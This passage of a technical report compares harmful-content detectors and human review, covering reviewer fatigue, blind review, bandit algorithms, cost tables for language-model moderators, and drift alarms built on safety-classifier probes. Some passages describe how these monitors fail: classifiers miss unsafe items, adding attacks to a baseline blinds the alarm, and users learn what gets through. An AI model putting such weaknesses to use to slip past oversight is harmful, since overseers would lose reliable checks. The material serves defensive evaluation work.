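Reviewers may also get tired. Moderators make hundreds to thousands of decisions per shift, according to *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), and *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that high workloads impair their attention and judgement. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a fact-checking study in which workers spent an average of 222 seconds per document in the first batch and 140 in the fourth, and quality fell in later batches. Fatigue or boredom could explain this, though workers also got faster as they learned the task.

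In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied disagreement and fatigue using simulated reviewers. Three language models, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, judged 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these models did.

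Turan then assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 cases and becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. In that case, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of actions let 22% through. Nobody measured this fatigue curve on people, so the percentages are only illustrative.

If fatigue works at all like this, B is at a disadvantage because it raises more than twice as many flags as A. If flags block outputs automatically, tired reviewers' wrong verdicts make B look worse than it is. But if only reviewers can stop harm, the harmful outputs that B flags and tired reviewers miss are a real drawback of using B.

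### Blind and duplicate review

In *blind review*, reviewers don't see which detector flagged an output, what score it got or what an earlier reviewer decided. The queue mixes flagged outputs with random unflagged ones. The operator can measure how much a warning influences verdicts by showing it to a random half of the reviewers.

*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) proposes such a test for the influence of earlier verdicts. Auditors who can't run an experiment can compare how error rates change over time in different teams. Suppose one team stops seeing earlier verdicts and its error rate falls from 12% to 8%, while another team's falls from 11% to 10% with no change in procedure. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, if both teams would otherwise have followed the same trend.

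Mixing B's flags with an equal number of unflagged outputs would reduce the harmful share of the queue from 45% to about 22%, which could make reviewers miss more harmful outputs. Mixing may still be better than a visible warning for comparing the detectors, since B can win even when reviewers' error rates are fairly high, as long as they are similar for both detectors.

Epping and colleagues tested ways to reduce the misses in a study of 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. People got feedback on about a third of the images, the ones with known answers. Raising the share of cancerous cells among those images from 20% to 50% made people miss fewer cancerous cells but raise more false alarms, even though the share among the other images stayed at 20%.

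Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, combined yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combined probabilities missed about 9% after recalibration, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Recalibration uses the known answers to adjust the estimates. For example, about 75% of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells, so recalibration raised estimates in that range.

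*Duplicate review* means two people judge the same output independently. If a tenth of the outputs get duplicate review, 500 reviews cover about 455 different outputs. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes a project in which two people read 9,000 of 90,000 images and agreed on about 90% of them. It suggests that this duplicate review may not have been the best use of reviewers' time.

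Disagreement between reviewers can reveal an unclear policy. In a synthetic example, Yang and colleagues find a kappa of 0.65 for one review question and 0.09 for another, which suggests the second question needs rewording. But agreement doesn't prove reviewers are right. Two reviewers who call every unflagged output harmless will agree on all of them and miss any harmful ones. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same suggestion.

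### Forgetting old verdicts

Even correct verdicts become less useful when traffic changes. Garivier and Moulines (*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, 2008) simulated three arms, one of which earned 0.4 on average, then 0.9 for 2,000 rounds, then 0.4 again. UCB1 switched to this arm quickly when it improved, but took very long to leave it when it got worse. If we ignore the rounds before the improvement, the arm would have to be chosen 8,000 more times at 0.4 after 2,000 times at 0.9 before its average fell to 0.5, which was what the best alternative earned.

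*Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. Its bonus is

√(ξ ln(min(*t*, τ)) / *n*),

where *n* counts the rounds in the window in which the arm was in charge and ξ is a constant. *Discounted UCB* instead reduces the weight of old rewards gradually, as Meta's moderation bandit does. Garivier and Moulines prove that, with a well-chosen window and a fixed number of changes, regret grows as √(*T* log *T*). No algorithm can guarantee less than order √*T*. UCB1's regret can reach order *T* / log *T* after a change, because it hardly ever tries arms that used to be bad. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) lists later algorithms with similar bounds, including some that try to detect changes.

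Forgetting old verdicts also shrinks an already small sample. Suppose people read 25 random unflagged outputs a day while B is the active classifier. In a year they find about 19 of its misses, but in a seven-day window they have a 70% chance of finding none. If the operator instead multiplies the weight of old verdicts by 0.9 each day, the effective sample size is about 19 days of reviews, in which people find one miss on average.

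Choosing between A and B takes fewer reviews, but a short window still keeps the algorithm from settling on B, because the bonus never becomes small enough. With the weighted rewards and variance-based bonus described earlier, a 30-day window would have the algorithm use A for about four days in every 30, indefinitely. With a seven-day window, it would use A for almost two days in every seven.

### When the mix of traffic changes

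The best detector can change even if no detector's accuracy does. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each. Hu compares their costs using

cost per item = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones. The rates are 18.6% and 8.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, and 27.2% and 7.5% for Gemma-2-9B. With λ = 10, these rates imply the following costs per 1,000 items:

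| Prevalence | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 151 | 193 | 277 | 100 |
| 5% | 364 | 220 | 296 | 500 |
| 50% | 2,754 | 528 | 511 | 5,000 |

Each of the three models has the lowest loss at one of these levels. The ranking also depends on how much weight a miss gets. OLMo beats Qwen up to a prevalence of about 16% if both errors count equally, but only up to about 2% if a miss counts ten times as much. At 1%, all three are worse than flagging nothing, so an operator would need stricter thresholds or a different model. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu includes only for reference, would have a loss of 81.

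The calculation assumes that error rates don't change when prevalence does, but those rates also depend on the kind of harm. Hu finds that ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier whose policy covers four types of harm, misses 50.2% of harmful items across the benchmarks. If users move to a type of misuse that a detector doesn't cover, its miss rate will rise.

### Detecting a change without labels

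An operator could keep old verdicts until it has evidence that the traffic has changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) looks for such evidence in a classifier's internal values. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm when suspicious verdicts become more common than usual. It needs no new labels until an alarm goes off.

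Sandoval and Topcu tested the corrections on the classifiers Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver. On two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. GPT-5 Nano, a language model, supplied the reference verdicts.

The tests of the alarms covered only Llama Guard 3. Each run added items from a harm category that the probes had not seen in training and gradually raised its share of traffic from zero to 30%. An alarm went off in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. The median share at the alarm was 11.5%, by which time about 420 items from the new category had arrived. Two further tests used harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked, and the median share at the alarm was 5.7%. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic.

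After an alarm, the system collects 300 labels and retrains the probes, making up to four attempts. This restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels per case, including those used to check the result. At 50 reviews a week, collecting 600 labels would take 12 weeks.

A few harmful outputs among 100,000 would probably not trigger such a monitor, since the alarms came when the new category made up several percent of traffic. Adding attacks to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic can also make it miss later ones. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another and added each to the baseline, the monitor missed two later categories, fraud and material harm. Without an alarm, the system collected no labels, so nobody could tell whether those changes were harmless. They didn't test the method on naturally changing traffic or use it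 to choose among detectors.

### Users who adapt to the detector

Users can change their behavior in response to the detector in use. Some give up when it blocks them, others rephrase their requests, and some learn which kinds of request get through. A and B then no longer receive comparable traffic, even if the operator alternates between them.

For example, suppose half of the users whose harmful requests a detector blocks try again once, and the detector blocks them again. Users with harmless requests don't retry. A gets 300 extra catches and B gets 400, so B's lead grows by 1,000 points even though the extra catches prevent no additional harm. Running B silently doesn't solve the problem, because users have adapted to A but not to B, so B may look better than it would after a month of blocking requests.

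Regret also changes meaning when traffic adapts to the algorithm's choices. Ordinary regret compares those choices with another detector on the same traffic, which the choices have already influenced. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret*, which compares the algorithm's results with those the operator would have had by using one detector from the start.

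Suppose choosing A in the first round causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the operator does next, while starting with B causes no loss. An algorithm that starts with A has no ordinary regret, because switching to B later can't help, but its policy regret grows in proportion to *T*. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth if the effects of past choices can last forever.

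If the effects last only *m* rounds, the operator can keep each detector in use for a longer block and give the algorithm one average per block. Arora and colleagues prove that policy regret then grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). But if users take a week to adapt and each block lasts four weeks, a quarter of each block's days still reflect the previous detector, and the operator gets only 13 averages a year.

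Deploying a detector can also change the behaviour it predicts as users adapt to it, which is called *performative prediction*. If people respond mildly enough and the operator sees every label, repeated retraining leads to a model that further retraining doesn't change. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider an operator who sees labels only for the cases the model accepts, such as approved loans. They prove that one round of retraining on those cases can produce a model as far from the one complete labels would give as the allowed settings permit, even when behaviour doesn't change.

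In the proof, every case is positive, but only 10% are of a type that the current model accepts. For a detector, this means that every output is harmful but only 10% are flagged. Reviewers confirm every flag, so retraining makes the detector more confident that this type is harmful, but also more confident that the other 90% are harmless.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unlabelled case a range of probabilities of being positive, based on similar labelled cases, and minimising a worst-case loss. For example, if 30% of the similar cases are positive and the unlabelled case's probability can differ from that by at most 15 percentage points, its range is 15% to 45%. If people respond mildly enough to the model, repeated retraining eventually keeps it within a bounded distance of the stable model, and narrower ranges give a smaller bound. In a lending simulation, this method came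 closer to the stable model than the alternatives that also lacked complete labels.

The operator still has to know how much the probability can differ between similar cases, which it can't learn from the accepted cases alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate this difference by accepting a small number of applicants at random.
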